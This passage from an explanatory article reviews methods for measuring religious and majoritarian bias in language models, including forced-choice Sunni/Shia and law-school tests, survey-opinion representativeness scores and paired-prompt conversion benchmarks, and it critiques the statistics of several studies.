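or about 10 percentage points each way. Such a model would usually score between 40% and 60%. In English, all 15 models did, with Shia shares from 43% to 56.5%, so chance could explain any one of these differences. GPT-4o's Hindi result is also within the range. Llama 3.2 3B, which chose the Sunni answer 75% of the time in Hindi, is well outside it.

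GPT-4o's 51.9% Shia share doesn't match any whole number of choices out of 88, since 45 would be 51.1% and 46 would be 52.3%. Either the researchers left out some responses, perhaps refusals, or they combined several runs. If they left some out, the margin of error is slightly wider.

A better way to compare languages is to look at the questions on which a model changed its answer between them. If language made no difference, about as many answers would switch from Shia to Sunni as the other way. McNemar's test calculates how likely chance would be to produce an imbalance at least as large as the one observed. For Llama 3.1 8B, 24 answers moved towards the Sunni side in Hindi and 9 towards the Shia side, an imbalance that chance would produce about 1% of the time. For GPT-4o, 17 moved towards the Sunni side and 22 towards the Shia side. Chance easily explains that difference, and its direction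 is the opposite of the shift the researchers describe in their text. Their description of DeepSeek-V3 contradicts the counts in the same way.

Only three of the 15 models gave significantly different answers depending on the language, and one of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, moved towards Shia answers in Hindi. The Bonferroni correction, a common safeguard against chance results when running many tests, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 15 tests the threshold becomes 0.33%, and none of the three models' results meets it.

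The models showed a clearer Sunni preference when they reasoned step by step before answering. In English, all 15 then chose Sunni answers more often than Shia ones, nine of them by more than the 10-point margin. GPT-4o's share of Sunni answers rose from 48% to 65%. This is probably the best evidence in SectEval for majoritarian bias, and it matters more now that many chatbots reason before they reply. However, the 15 results are not independent, because the models answered the same questions and were trained on similar text.

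The order of the options could also affect the results. Option A is the Shia answer in all four sample questions that Maheshwari and colleagues print. If the whole test follows this order, a model that tends to pick A would seem to favour Shia Islam. Asking each question twice, with the options reversed the second time, would remove the problem.

The balance between Sunni and Shia answers also varied by topic, so a model can look balanced overall while leaning one way on doctrine and the other on daily practice. Across all 15 models, 62% of the English answers on history and faith were Shia, while 58% of those on fasting, pilgrimage and marriage were Sunni. On prayer and worship, the English answers were split almost exactly in half, but 60% of the Hindi answers were Sunni.

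Telling the model where the user came from affected its answers much more than changing the language did. In English, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the Sunni answer 9% of the time when the prompt included "I am from Iran" and 64% of the time when the country was Saudi Arabia. In Hindi, the same change of country raised the share of Sunni answers from 9% to 80% for Grok 4 Fast, but only from 78% to 80% for Llama 3.2 3B.

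Adapting answers to the user's country will often give users the answer that fits them, since most Iranians, for example, are Shia. But it replaces a bias toward the largest branch worldwide with a bias toward the largest branch in that country. Iran's Sunni minority and Pakistan's millions of Shias would get worse answers after mentioning their country if the model assumed they belonged to the national majority.

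The test also doesn't define a fair result. If fairness means equal shares, a model should choose Shia answers half the time. But only 10 to 15% of the world's Muslims are Shia, so that model would choose Shia answers three to five times as often as their share of the population. A model that matched the population would choose Sunni answers about 85 to 90% of the time, and would seem heavily biased if judged by equal shares.

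A forced-choice test shows which practice a model favors when it must pick one. In ordinary use, a chatbot can describe both, so a model with a strong Sunni preference on the test might still give good answers in conversation.

### Choosing among four law schools

Abdelaal and colleagues ran a forced-choice test using 800 questions from IslamicMMLU. The four options in each question are the correct rulings of four different Sunni schools, in shuffled order. A model with no preference would choose each school about 25% of the time.

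Gemini 3 Flash came close to this, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time. Models that specialise in Arabic chose Hanafi rulings in 32 to 33% of cases. The researchers suggest that these models learned from text from the Gulf, where they believe Hanafi law predominates. That explanation is doubtful, since Saudi Arabia and Qatar are traditionally Hanbali. More accurate models tended to choose more evenly, but the correlation was moderate, with exceptions.

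The researchers used a chi-squared test to compare each model's choices with equal shares, and applied a Bonferroni correction for 26 models. After the correction, a result is significant only if its chi-squared value exceeds about 14.9. They report that only the result for Claude Opus 4.5, with a value of 16.06, remained significant.

That result is hard to reconcile with 800 questions. With equal shares, each school should get 200 answers, but 35.6% of 800 is about 285. The Hanbali choices alone therefore contribute

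(285 − 200)² / 200 ≈ 36

to GPT-5.1's chi-squared value. Even if the model divided its other answers equally among the remaining schools, they would add another 12. The total of at least 48 is more than three times the threshold.

The reported results make sense if the researchers put percentages into the formula instead of counts, as though each model had answered only 100 questions. GPT-5.1's lowest possible value would then be about 6, which is below the threshold. The researchers do not state which numbers they used, but if they used percentages and the models answered all 800 questions, the correct values would be eight times larger. GPT-5.1's result would be significant, and so would those of the Arabic models, since a Hanafi share of 32% gives a value of at least 21. Gemini 3 Flash's value would rise from 0.32 to about 2.6, which is still consistent with no preference. "One model in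 26" is therefore probably a serious undercount.

A model may also show a significant preference for a school's answers without favoring the school itself. For example, one question asks whether a previously married woman can marry without a guardian. In the Hanafi option, the marriage is valid, while the other three options give the opposite answer in different words. A model that consistently sided with the majority of schools would never choose the Hanafi option on such questions, so it would look biased against the school with the most followers.

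## Comparing a model's opinions with surveys of each group

Accuracy tests cannot use questions that have no correct answer, such as how important religion should be in public life. But pollsters have asked thousands of people many of these questions and recorded each person's religion, so researchers can ask a model the same questions and see which religious group's answers are closest to the model's. If a model's default opinions on Indian society are much closer to those of Hindus than to those of Muslims, that is a sign of majoritarian bias.

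### From a survey question to a score

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* set out the method that many later studies follow. The researchers took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center's polls of Americans and gave each one to nine models as plain text with lettered options. They read off the probability that the model assigned to each letter as its next word, ignored all other words and rescaled the letters' probabilities to add up to 1. For example, if the letters A to D get probabilities of 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, dividing each by their total of 0.50 gives 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. The researchers treated these percentages as the model's distribution of opinion. They compared refusals separately, because "refused" has no place on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all".

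The next step is to measure how far this distribution is from a group's answers. Here are invented figures for the question "How important is religion in your life?"

| | Very | Rather | Not very | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| Model | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| People, running total | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| Model, running total | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
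| Gap between totals | 30 | 25 | 10 | 0 |

The Wasserstein distance W is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving all the answers by one option counts as 1. It equals the sum of the gaps in the last row, which is 0.65 here. The representativeness score for a question with N ordered options is

score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

This gives 1 − 0.65/3 = 0.78. A model's overall score is the average over all questions, and 1 is a perfect match.

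Two other common measures are the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Zheng and colleagues used for invented characters, and the Hellinger distance:

H = √(½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

Here p and q are the model's and the group's shares for each option. The Hellinger distance also runs from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap), so lower is better on both measures. Both ignore the order of the options, unlike the Wasserstein score. If everyone in a group answers "very important", a model that always answers "rather important" gets a representativeness score of 0.67, and one that always answers "not at all important" gets 0. The other two measures give both models the worst possible result.

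Researchers can also ask the model to state what percentage of people would choose each option, instead of reading the letters' probabilities. The two methods can disagree. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three models to answer as members of particular national groups, and the most likely answer differed between the methods for 37% of questions. In a wider test of six models, the letter probabilities were too concentrated on one or two options, while the stated percentages were slightly more evenly spread than people's real answers. The letter probabilities are the better guide to a model's default answer because they come closer to what it would answer, while the stated percentages come closer to the information a model has about a group.

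### Why each group needs its own score

In a hypothetical country, 80% of people belong to a majority and 20% to a minority. If 90% of the majority and 20% of the minority answer yes to a question, 76% of the whole country does. For a yes-or-no question, the representativeness score is 1 minus the difference between the model's yes share and that of the group it is compared with.

| Model's yes share | Score against nation | Against majority | Against minority |
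|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 76% | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| 62% | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 50% (coin toss) | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

A model that copies the majority exactly, at 90%, scores 0.86 against the nation but only 0.30 against the minority. A model at 62% gets the same national score, but its scores against the two groups are much closer together. A test for majoritarian bias therefore has to score each group separately. The Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger measures, where lower values mean a closer match, have the same problem. For the model at 90%, they are 0.03 and 0.13 against the nation, but 0.40 and 0.54 against the minority.

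The same thing can happen with real data. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes a language model adapted to imitate survey respondents. On one measure, its agreement with people's answers was 0.85 overall but 0.40 among conservatives. The subgroups were small, so the exact gap is uncertain.

Group scores can be misleading too. The coin toss in the last row reflects no opinion, yet it scores better against the minority than against the majority because the minority's answers are closer to an even split.

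### Protestants and atheists in early OpenAI models

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* did score groups separately. These are its results for some of the religious groups in the United States:

| Model | Protestants | Catholics | Muslims | Hindus | Atheists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 0.787 | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.775 | 0.759 |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.704 | 0.702 | 0.706 |
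| text-davinci-002 | 0.755 | 0.759 | 0.729 | 0.728 | 0.765 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.694 | 0.701 | 0.696 | 0.706 | 0.713 |

The opinions of OpenAI's base model davinci were closer to those of Protestants than to those of atheists, while the opinions of the post-trained text-davinci-003 were closer to those of atheists. The researchers found that OpenAI's post-trained models generally moved towards the opinions of liberal, educated and less religious Americans. These groups resemble the people who rated the models' answers, as OpenAI had described them, which fits the idea that raters pass on their own outlook.

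The table doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because the reversal first appears in text-davinci-002, which OpenAI built on a different base model from davinci. Different training text could also be responsible. The earlier text-davinci-001 was still slightly closer to Protestants. So was a post-trained model from AI21 Labs, by 0.797 to 0.770.

The scores also depend on how united each group is. For most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, which lowered its score against every group because real groups are divided. Such a model will tend to look closest to a group whose members mostly agree. Sampling error also tends to lower the scores for small groups, since a poll of 4,000 Americans may include only about 40 Hindus. Both effects matter when the gaps are only 0.02 to 0.03.

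In this study, a score comparing a model with Protestants mostly reflects opinions on topics other than religion. The polls covered guns, driverless cars, privacy and many other subjects, and only about a dozen questions concerned religion. On those questions, the two later OpenAI models were closest to conservatives, although they tended to be liberal on other topics. Prompting models to answer as a member of a particular group modestly improved most scores, but the groups that a model matched worst generally still had lower scores than the others. These models are now of historical interest, but the same problems in interpreting scores affect newer studies.

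### Religion in Asian surveys

In *Mind the Gap*, Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026) applied the same score to Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories, including India, Sri Lanka, Indonesia and Japan. They counted a question as religious if it contained the word "religion" or "religious". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 90.2% on these questions and 95.2% on the others, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 89.9% and 94.6%. They concluded that models consistently fail to represent religious opinion accurately.

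Their breakdown by topic gives this conclusion less support:

| Topic | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Government and politics | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Other non-religious questions | 92.8% | 89.5% |
| Demographics | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| Religion | 90.2% | 89.9% |

Religion is not the lowest-scoring category for either model, although the paper says it is. The paper also gives the same scores for politics as for non-religious questions overall. Either nearly all the non-religious questions were about politics, or the five-point gap is only between religion and politics, the topic on which both models scored highest. Religion scored 2.6 points lower than the "other" questions for GPT-4o mini and 0.4 points higher for Gemini.

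The researchers' primary measures, Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger, were nearly the same on religious questions as on other questions. For GPT-4o mini, one was higher and the other lower, each by less than 0.01. For Gemini, both were almost 0.02 lower, which means its answers matched the surveys slightly better on religious questions.

Shankar and colleagues also had people translate the questions into local languages. This improved the Jensen–Shannon result for the three smaller models they report in detail:

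| Model and place | Jensen–Shannon, English | Jensen–Shannon, local language | Hellinger, English | Hellinger, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, Sri Lanka (Sinhala) | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B, South Korea (Korean) | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Taiwan (Chinese) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The paper's discussion includes a warning that local languages sometimes widen the gaps, but none of these figures got worse. Sinhala is the language of Sri Lanka's mostly Buddhist majority, and the table has no comparable result for Tamil, which most of the island's Hindus speak. A better match with national opinion in Sinhala could therefore mean a better match with the majority's opinion alone.

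Llama matched Taiwanese opinion very badly in either language, yet the paper lists a representativeness score of 0.95 beside these figures. A Hellinger distance of 0.86 means that at least 74% of the answers would have to move by one option or more to match the survey. For the score to be 0.95 as well, a typical question would need about 16 options, so the 0.95 probably describes the non-religious questions.

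None of these scores shows how well a model matches a minority's opinions, because they all compare the model with the opinion of the whole nation, which in India is mostly Hindu opinion. Pew recorded each respondent's religion, so the same survey could have produced separate scores for Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs.

The paper's evidence on minorities comes instead from tests of stereotyping, chiefly IndiBias. This test gives a model positive and negative scenarios about Indian religious groups and asks which are more plausible. The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, and subtracted each group's positive rating from its negative one. A score above zero means that the model found negative descriptions of the group more plausible. GPT-4o mini's scores were:

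- Shia Muslims +28.9, Sunni Muslims +23.3, Jains +16.8 and Parsis +16.5
- Buddhists +4.3, Bahá'ís +4.1 and Bohra Muslims −1.2
- Christians −5.0, Sikhs −9.3, Sufis −10.1 and Hindus −13.0

The majority has the most favourable score, as a simple majority effect would predict, but group size doesn't explain the other scores. Christians and Sikhs are each about 2% of India's population and scored well, while Sunnis, who are far more numerous, scored badly. Most Sufis are Sunni, so the label affects the score as well as the people it describes. The differences may also be small. If the ratings follow the usual chess scale, a lead of 29 points corresponds to winning about 54% of games, and the paper gives no margins of error. Even a large difference would be evidence of stereotyping rather than majoritarian bias.

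### When answers for different countries cluster together

Researchers often try to obtain a group's opinions from a model by telling it to answer as a member of that group. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave ten models a 24-question values survey in 20 languages and told them to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries. People's actual answers to this survey differ widely between countries, but the models' answers for all 20 clustered near the middle of almost every scale.

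This clustering makes some countries look well represented by accident. India had the smallest difference between the models' answers and the real ones, but only because Indian answers are close to the average of all countries. The researchers therefore proposed a deviation ratio:

deviation ratio = country's distance from the global average / model's distance from the country

By this formula, a model that gave the global average for every country would always score 1. The United States scored 1.99, Germany 1.13, and Japan, India and Spain just above 1. The other 15 countries scored below 1, so on average the models did worse on them than they would have by giving the global average. (This reading relies on the printed formula. Part of the paper's text instead describes the numerator as the model's distance from the average.) The ranking does not divide simply between Christian and Muslim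 countries. Bangladesh came last with 0.59, but mostly Catholic Portugal, at 0.62, scored below mostly Muslim Iran and Egypt, at 0.83 and 0.80.

Liu and colleagues found a similar accidental match. When the open model OLMo 3.1 stated percentages without being told to represent any country, Mongolia was its second-closest match out of 66 countries and regions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly across the options, so they resembled the model's fairly even percentages, as in the coin-toss problem from the worked example. Researchers can check for this by calculating how a coin toss and an average respondent would score against each group, and giving the model credit only for doing better.

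### How much the format changes the answer

A more basic objection is that a model may not have stable opinions to compare. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind survey comparisons on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The stability assumption is that a model's opinions stay much the same when a question's format changes but its meaning does not. The researchers used 180 survey questions, including "How important is religion in your life?" They reversed the numbering, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important", and asked for either the number or the full text of the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data. A study could therefore mistake the effect of reversed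 numbering for a difference between cultures.

The researchers also looked for preferences that models did not state directly. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in pairs that expressed opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models then rated the letters. The researchers varied whether the model compared two letters or rated each alone, how many points the scale had, whether the model gave reasons, and which role it played. Across six kinds of value, 14 of the 24 comparisons showed a statistically significant change. Asking for reasons had the largest effect, shifting the preference for long-term over short-term thinking by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. The results for attitudes to hierarchy hardly changed.

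The extrapolation assumption is that a model which agrees with a culture on some issues will agree with it on others. To test this, the researchers had the models answer for 65 countries and sorted the countries into clusters, using either all six kinds of value or only some of them. Clusters based on only one or two kinds resembled those based on all six little better than random groupings did. The same was true of people's real answers, so the result casts doubt on short questionnaires as much as on models. For example, agreement with Hindus about family life wouldn't show that a model shares their views on conversion.

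The steerability assumption is that a prompt can make a model answer like people from a given country. To test this, the researchers told models to answer as a typical person from each of 15 countries and compared the answers with survey data. The average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the distance between two countries' answers. With automatically improved prompts that included example answers, the ratio fell to 1.94. The researchers conclude that people from other countries represent a country's opinions better than a model does.

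That comparison is a harsh test of the models, because the survey data appears to consist of national averages. Suppose half the people in a country call religion very important and half call it not at all important. The average falls in the middle, far from anyone's answer, so a real citizen could fail this test too. The large improvement from better prompts also suggests that the original prompt caused part of the failure.

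In the paper's last experiment, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell revisited other researchers' finding that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. They had the model choose between saving people from two countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and its answers ranked the countries. But it chose "no preference" every time once they added that as a fifth option. A researcher could therefore easily produce either result by including or omitting a neutral option. The ranking may still be meaningful, because a neutral option can hide a preference that matters when a model has to choose, as it does when it describes a single wedding.

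### What survives of the method

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell do not consider survey comparisons fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers publish their plans before running a test, which makes it harder to select convenient results, and deliberately look for changes to the test that would overturn a finding. Some findings hold up under such changes. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* shuffled the answer options and reworded the prompts, and the scores moved a little, but the models remained closest to the same groups.

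Broad patterns in models' answers are more reliable than precise positions. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models ten questions that researchers use to place countries on a map of cultural values. Two models refused so many questions that they could not be placed. The other ten, including Chinese ones, all fell in the self-expression half of the map, where Western countries are concentrated. But changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units, which is as far apart as some countries are.

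The map's other axis runs from traditional to secular values and partly reflects how important people consider God to be. Six models were on the secular side and four on the traditional side. These results are therefore much stronger evidence that models lean towards individualism than that they are all secular.

Nguyen and Ahmad also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question. The noise is how much a model's answer varies with wording and chance, and the signal is how much the models differ from one another. Noise exceeded signal in 49 of 117 cases (42%). Even replacing the survey's "How important is God" with "the role of God" raised the typical ratio for that question from 0.95 to 1.45. But the ratio measures how well a question distinguishes between models. If every model gave nearly the same Western answer, the signal would be tiny and the ratio could be high, even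 though the models shared a real bias.

How a researcher collects the answers can matter as much as the wording. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared American respondents with a Mistral model that reasoned before answering. With randomly drawn answers, the model's average squared difference from the Americans was 0.022, similar to the difference between two Western countries. When the software always chose the most likely next word, the difference was 0.188, more than twice that between Germany and Iran.

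The version with the close match also failed to reproduce how people's answers to different questions are related. People who want religion to play a larger role in society, for example, may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how strongly each answer predicted the others and found that the model's pattern differed from the Americans' by 1.62, while the patterns of any two countries in the study differed by at most 0.95. A model can therefore match a group's average on every question and still combine the answers in ways that the group's members rarely do.

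Survey answers are also weak evidence of how a model will behave in other tasks. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) cites a finding by Shen and colleagues that the values models expressed under three common methods were only weakly related to their behaviour in realistic scenarios. A model whose survey answers fall halfway between those of Hindus and Muslims could still describe a Hindu wedding every time it is asked to describe a wedding.

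## Swapping the group named in otherwise identical questions

Paired prompts, which are identical except for the group they name, test a model's behaviour more directly than a survey does. Suppose one landlord asks a chatbot what to do about a Muslim tenant who is two weeks late with the rent, and another asks the same about a Christian tenant. Religion has no bearing on late rent, so if the model usually suggests a friendly reminder for the Christian and a formal notice for the Muslim, it is treating the two tenants unequally.

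Other swaps should change the answer. Advice on cooking for a Muslim guest should mention pork and alcohol, and advice on cooking for a Hindu guest should mention beef. Paired prompts can show that an answer depends on the group, but a person still has to decide whether the difference is justified.

Adding a version of the question that names no religion helps detect majoritarian bias. If "a tenant" and "a Christian tenant" get the same advice while "a Muslim tenant" gets different advice, the model is treating Christians as the default. There were hints of this pattern in the tone of the financial advisers' emails.

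Swapping the group always changes the question in other small ways. In a mostly Christian country, people rarely mention that a tenant is Christian, so including the word "Christian" may suggest that religion matters to the story. Replacing "Michael" with "Mohammed" avoids this problem but also changes the tenant's likely ethnicity.

### Comparing a swap with a rewording

A model may change its answer when only the wording of a question changes, as people do in surveys. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, asked DeepSeek-R1 to answer 919 medical exam questions, then asked them again with the patient's gender swapped. The model changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they reworded one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1%. Without the rewording test, a researcher could have mistaken the full 14.9% for an effect of gender.

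They therefore recommend comparing every swap with a rewording that changes about the same share of the text, because longer edits change more answers. On one question about medical care, the rate of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the reworded share grew from 5% to 60%. When they applied this comparison to an earlier study of medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, and none concerned gender.

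The comparison can still detect real effects. Swapping the gender in a patient's notes changed 87% of a small Llama model's answers to "Is this patient male?" In a test with short biographies, making the person female lowered the odds that a Qwen model would choose "professor" over "nurse". This effect was clear in the model's probabilities but changed very few of its answers, so counting only changed answers would have made it look negligible.

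Swapping the group may have a small effect even if it changes the answers no more than rewording the question does. Yang and colleagues point out that rewording can slightly change a question's meaning, which makes the comparison stricter than it should be. None of their tests concerned religion, but a researcher who swaps "Muslim" for "Jewish" faces the same problem.

### Asking about conversion in both directions

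The largest test of this kind on religion is reported in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, published in May 2026 by the group behind the AllFaith benchmark. The researchers wrote to 20 models as a lifelong member of one religion who was "now feeling drawn toward becoming" a member of another, and asked for the model's thoughts.

The researchers used 14 categories:

- Catholic, evangelical Protestant and mainline Protestant
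- Sunni and Shia Muslim
- Hindu, Buddhist, Sikh and Jewish
- Bahá'í, Latter-day Saint and Jehovah's Witness
- atheist and agnostic

Each of the 14 groups can be the starting point for a move to any of the other 13, which gives 14 × 13 = 182 ordered pairs. The 20 models each answered once per pair, for a total of 3,640 answers. An LLM judge scored each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the move) to 7 (strongly encourages it), with 4 as neutral. Its scores were close to those of human raters.

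For each religion r, J is a model's average score for joining it and L is the average score for leaving it. With R religions, the main measures are

supportiveness = (1/R) Σ (J_r + L_r − 8)

asymmetry = (1/R) Σ |J_r − L_r|

directional preference of r = J_r − L_r

Supportiveness shows whether a model tends to encourage conversion in general. The 8 is twice the neutral score. Asymmetry measures how differently the model treats joining and leaving the same religion. Directional preference shows whether the model favors joining or leaving, and the researchers averaged it over all 20 models to rank the religions.

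Imagine a test with only two religions, A and B. The model's answer to someone converting from B to A scores 5, and its answer to someone converting from A to B scores 3.

| | Joining | Leaving | Directional preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion A | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Religion B | 3 | 5 | −2 |

Supportiveness is (5 + 3 − 8 + 3 + 5 − 8) / 2 = 0, so the model looks neutral about conversion. Asymmetry is (2 + 2) / 2 = 2, because it consistently favours A. A model that scored 6 in both directions would have a supportiveness of 4 and an asymmetry of 0. The researchers would accept a model that encourages everyone or one that urges everyone to be careful, but they are concerned about models that do one for some religions and the other for the rest.

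Directional preferences always add to zero across religions, because every conversion means joining one religion and leaving another. Suppose a model scores 1 for joining Jehovah's Witnesses, 7 for leaving them, and 4 for every other conversion. Jehovah's Witnesses then have a directional preference of −6, and each of the other 13 religions gets about +0.46, even though the model treats those 13 identically. A slightly positive value is therefore not evidence that a model favours a religion.

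Asymmetry can't be negative, so random variation pushes it above zero. Each joining or leaving score is an average over 13 pairs. If individual scores had a standard deviation of one point, a model with no preferences would typically have an asymmetry of about 0.3. The finding that all 20 models were asymmetric therefore means little unless we also know the size and consistency of the differences.

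### Which religions the models favoured

Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism had the highest average directional preferences. Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism had the lowest. All 20 models favoured Catholicism and all 20 disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses. If each model's direction were an independent coin toss, all 20 would agree about a given religion about once in 500,000 times. Chance is a poor explanation for this agreement, even though the models aren't independent, since they learned from similar text and had the same judge.

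The models agreed much less about the others. For nine of the 14 categories, there was no large majority in either direction. Buddhism looked balanced on average only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it while GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and two other models strongly disfavoured it. A Buddhist who uses only one chatbot is exposed to that model's bias rather than to the average across models.

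The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in scores came from each source:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Religion the user is joining | 17.9% |
| Religion the user is leaving | 12.3% |
| Model's general tendency | 14.8% |
| Model's treatment of particular religions | 21.1% |
| Everything else | 34.0% |

Religion accounts for 30% in total, and the model and its interaction with religion together account for 36%. The last row includes random variation and anything specific to one pair, such as a move from Sunni to Shia Islam.

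Grok 4.20 had the highest asymmetry. It warned a Catholic drawn to Buddhism against "spiritual tourism", and the judge gave the answer a 2. When a Buddhist was drawn to Catholicism, it suggested that the feeling might be what Christians call grace, and the answer scored 7. Only Anthropic's models discouraged conversion on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended that an agnostic drawn to the Latter-day Saints talk to former members as well as devoted ones, and its answer scored 3. DeepSeek's chat model wrote as though it belonged to the church ("we believe in continuing revelation") and scored 7.

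A low directional preference can mean two quite different things. The paper compares the odds of encouragement for atheism and Jehovah's Witnesses with those for Catholicism:

| | Encourages joining | Encourages leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Atheism | odds 17% lower | odds 103% higher |
| Jehovah's Witnesses | odds 67% lower | odds 58% higher |

These are differences in odds, which are larger than the differences in probability. If a model encouraged half of the people leaving Catholicism, it would encourage about 61% of those leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses and 67% of those leaving atheism. The models tended to support people becoming atheists, but supported people giving up atheism even more. They discouraged people from joining the Jehovah's Witnesses and encouraged them to leave.

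This may explain why Christianity Daily's headline, *Study finds AI models most favor agnosticism*, contradicts the paper. The models supported people who wanted to become agnostics, but they supported people leaving agnosticism more, so it was among the three lowest in the ranking. An article on the National Catholic Reporter's website also differs from the paper. It described 14 models, not 20, and listed mainline Protestants and Sikhs as somewhat favoured, but not the Bahá'ís. According to Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark*, Grok was negative about Bahá'ís, which can be true even though the average over all the models was positive.

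The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. More than a third of the variation depended on the model, so the successors may not have the same preferences.

### Does size predict treatment?

The ranking does not follow group size, even roughly. Catholics number well over a billion, Sikhs about 25 to 30 million, and Bahá'ís fewer than 10 million. Jehovah's Witnesses, at about nine million, are similar in number to the Bahá'ís but ranked at the opposite end. Among the largest groups, Catholicism ranked at the top, while Hinduism and Sunni Islam were close to the middle.

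A group's size within the United States doesn't explain the ranking either. Evangelical Protestants outnumber Catholics there, but Catholicism was the only religious group that every model favoured. The amount of text a group writes doesn't explain it, since Jehovah's Witnesses publish a great deal online, and auditors found their material in 37 languages of a single web dataset. What other people write about them may matter more, though the study did not examine training data.

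The low scores of atheism and agnosticism also make it harder to say that models have a secular outlook. A model that steered users toward that outlook should be more enthusiastic about becoming an atheist than about ceasing to be one. But a model can leave religion out of advice on grief and still warmly support a user who says they are drawn to a church, perhaps because it tends to agree with whatever the user wants.

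These results count against the general claim that models treat larger religions better. They are weaker evidence about majoritarian bias itself, because the prompt names both religions, so the model doesn't have to assume one. A version in which the user says only "my religion" would show which religion the model assumes.

### Real differences between religions

Religions differ in ways that should affect advice about joining them. Some don't accept converts. In others, leaving has serious consequences. Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, are known for shunning former members, including relatives. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned this practice, along with failed prophecies and deaths after refused blood transfusions, in answers that scored 1. Someone thinking of joining would want to know about the shunning, so leaving it out for the sake of balance would make the advice worse.

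The researchers decline to judge whether the asymmetries amount to religious bias. They suggest that models may be responding to the commitment a religion requires, its effect on families or its openness to new members. CEFE-AI was less careful in its slides for an interfaith meeting, where it called the same result "consistent bias". The paper is not entirely consistent, because the researchers conclude that the models' current behaviour is clearly unsatisfactory while admitting that nobody knows what ideal behaviour would be.

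Asking about each pair in both directions rules out some explanations other than bias. Catholic and Buddhist teachings are equally far apart whichever way someone converts, so that distance cannot explain why Grok scored 2 in one direction and 7 in the other. Only a difference between the religions, such as how hard each is to leave, could justify treating the directions differently.

The known differences between the religions don't fit the results very well. Serious consequences for leaving are a reason for caution about both joining and leaving, but the models' answers encouraged people to leave the Jehovah's Witnesses. Leaving Islam is a crime in some countries, yet the answers about joining and leaving it were nearly symmetrical. Neither Judaism nor Sikhism generally seeks converts, but the answers were roughly balanced for Judaism and favoured Sikhism.

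Disagreement between models is perhaps the best reply to the objection. The facts about Buddhism are the same for every model, so they can't justify strong encouragement from one and strong discouragement from another. This argument doesn't work for Jehovah's Witnesses, because all 20 models agreed and may have learned either the same facts or the same prejudice.

One way to test whether a religion's name affects a model's advice would be to describe the religion's practices without naming it. For example, the prompt could describe a group that shuns former members and refuses blood transfusions. If the model gave the same warnings with and without the name, the practices would explain its advice, but if adding the name made the warnings much stronger, the advice would depend partly on the name.

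The researchers checked whether the results depended on the wording. They changed "feeling drawn" to "have decided", made the old religion less central to the user's life, or added that the user's family would be supportive. The scores moved, but each religion stayed in roughly the same position relative to the others. This is reassuring, since the changes went beyond rewording. But the check covered only three models and four categories (Catholic, Jewish, Jehovah's Witness and atheist). It left out Sikhism and the Bahá'í Faith, the two small religions that provide the strongest evidence against the idea that size matters.

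### Marginalised and dominant groups in 25 countries

Whether a group is dominant can depend on the country. Elsafoury and Hartmann (2025), in *Out of Sight Out of Mind*, therefore compared 270 marginalised groups with 60 dominant ones in Britain, the United States, Germany, Egypt and the other 21 Arab countries. They classed a group as marginalised if it was small, lacked power or both. A small group can hold power, as the Alawite minority did in Syria until December 2024.

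The study covered 23 models and looked for hostile associations, not for defaults. Its main results come from an older type of model that fills in missing words. The researchers inserted each group into pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as an insult or a compliment, and calculated

score = pairs in which the model favours the insulting version / all pairs

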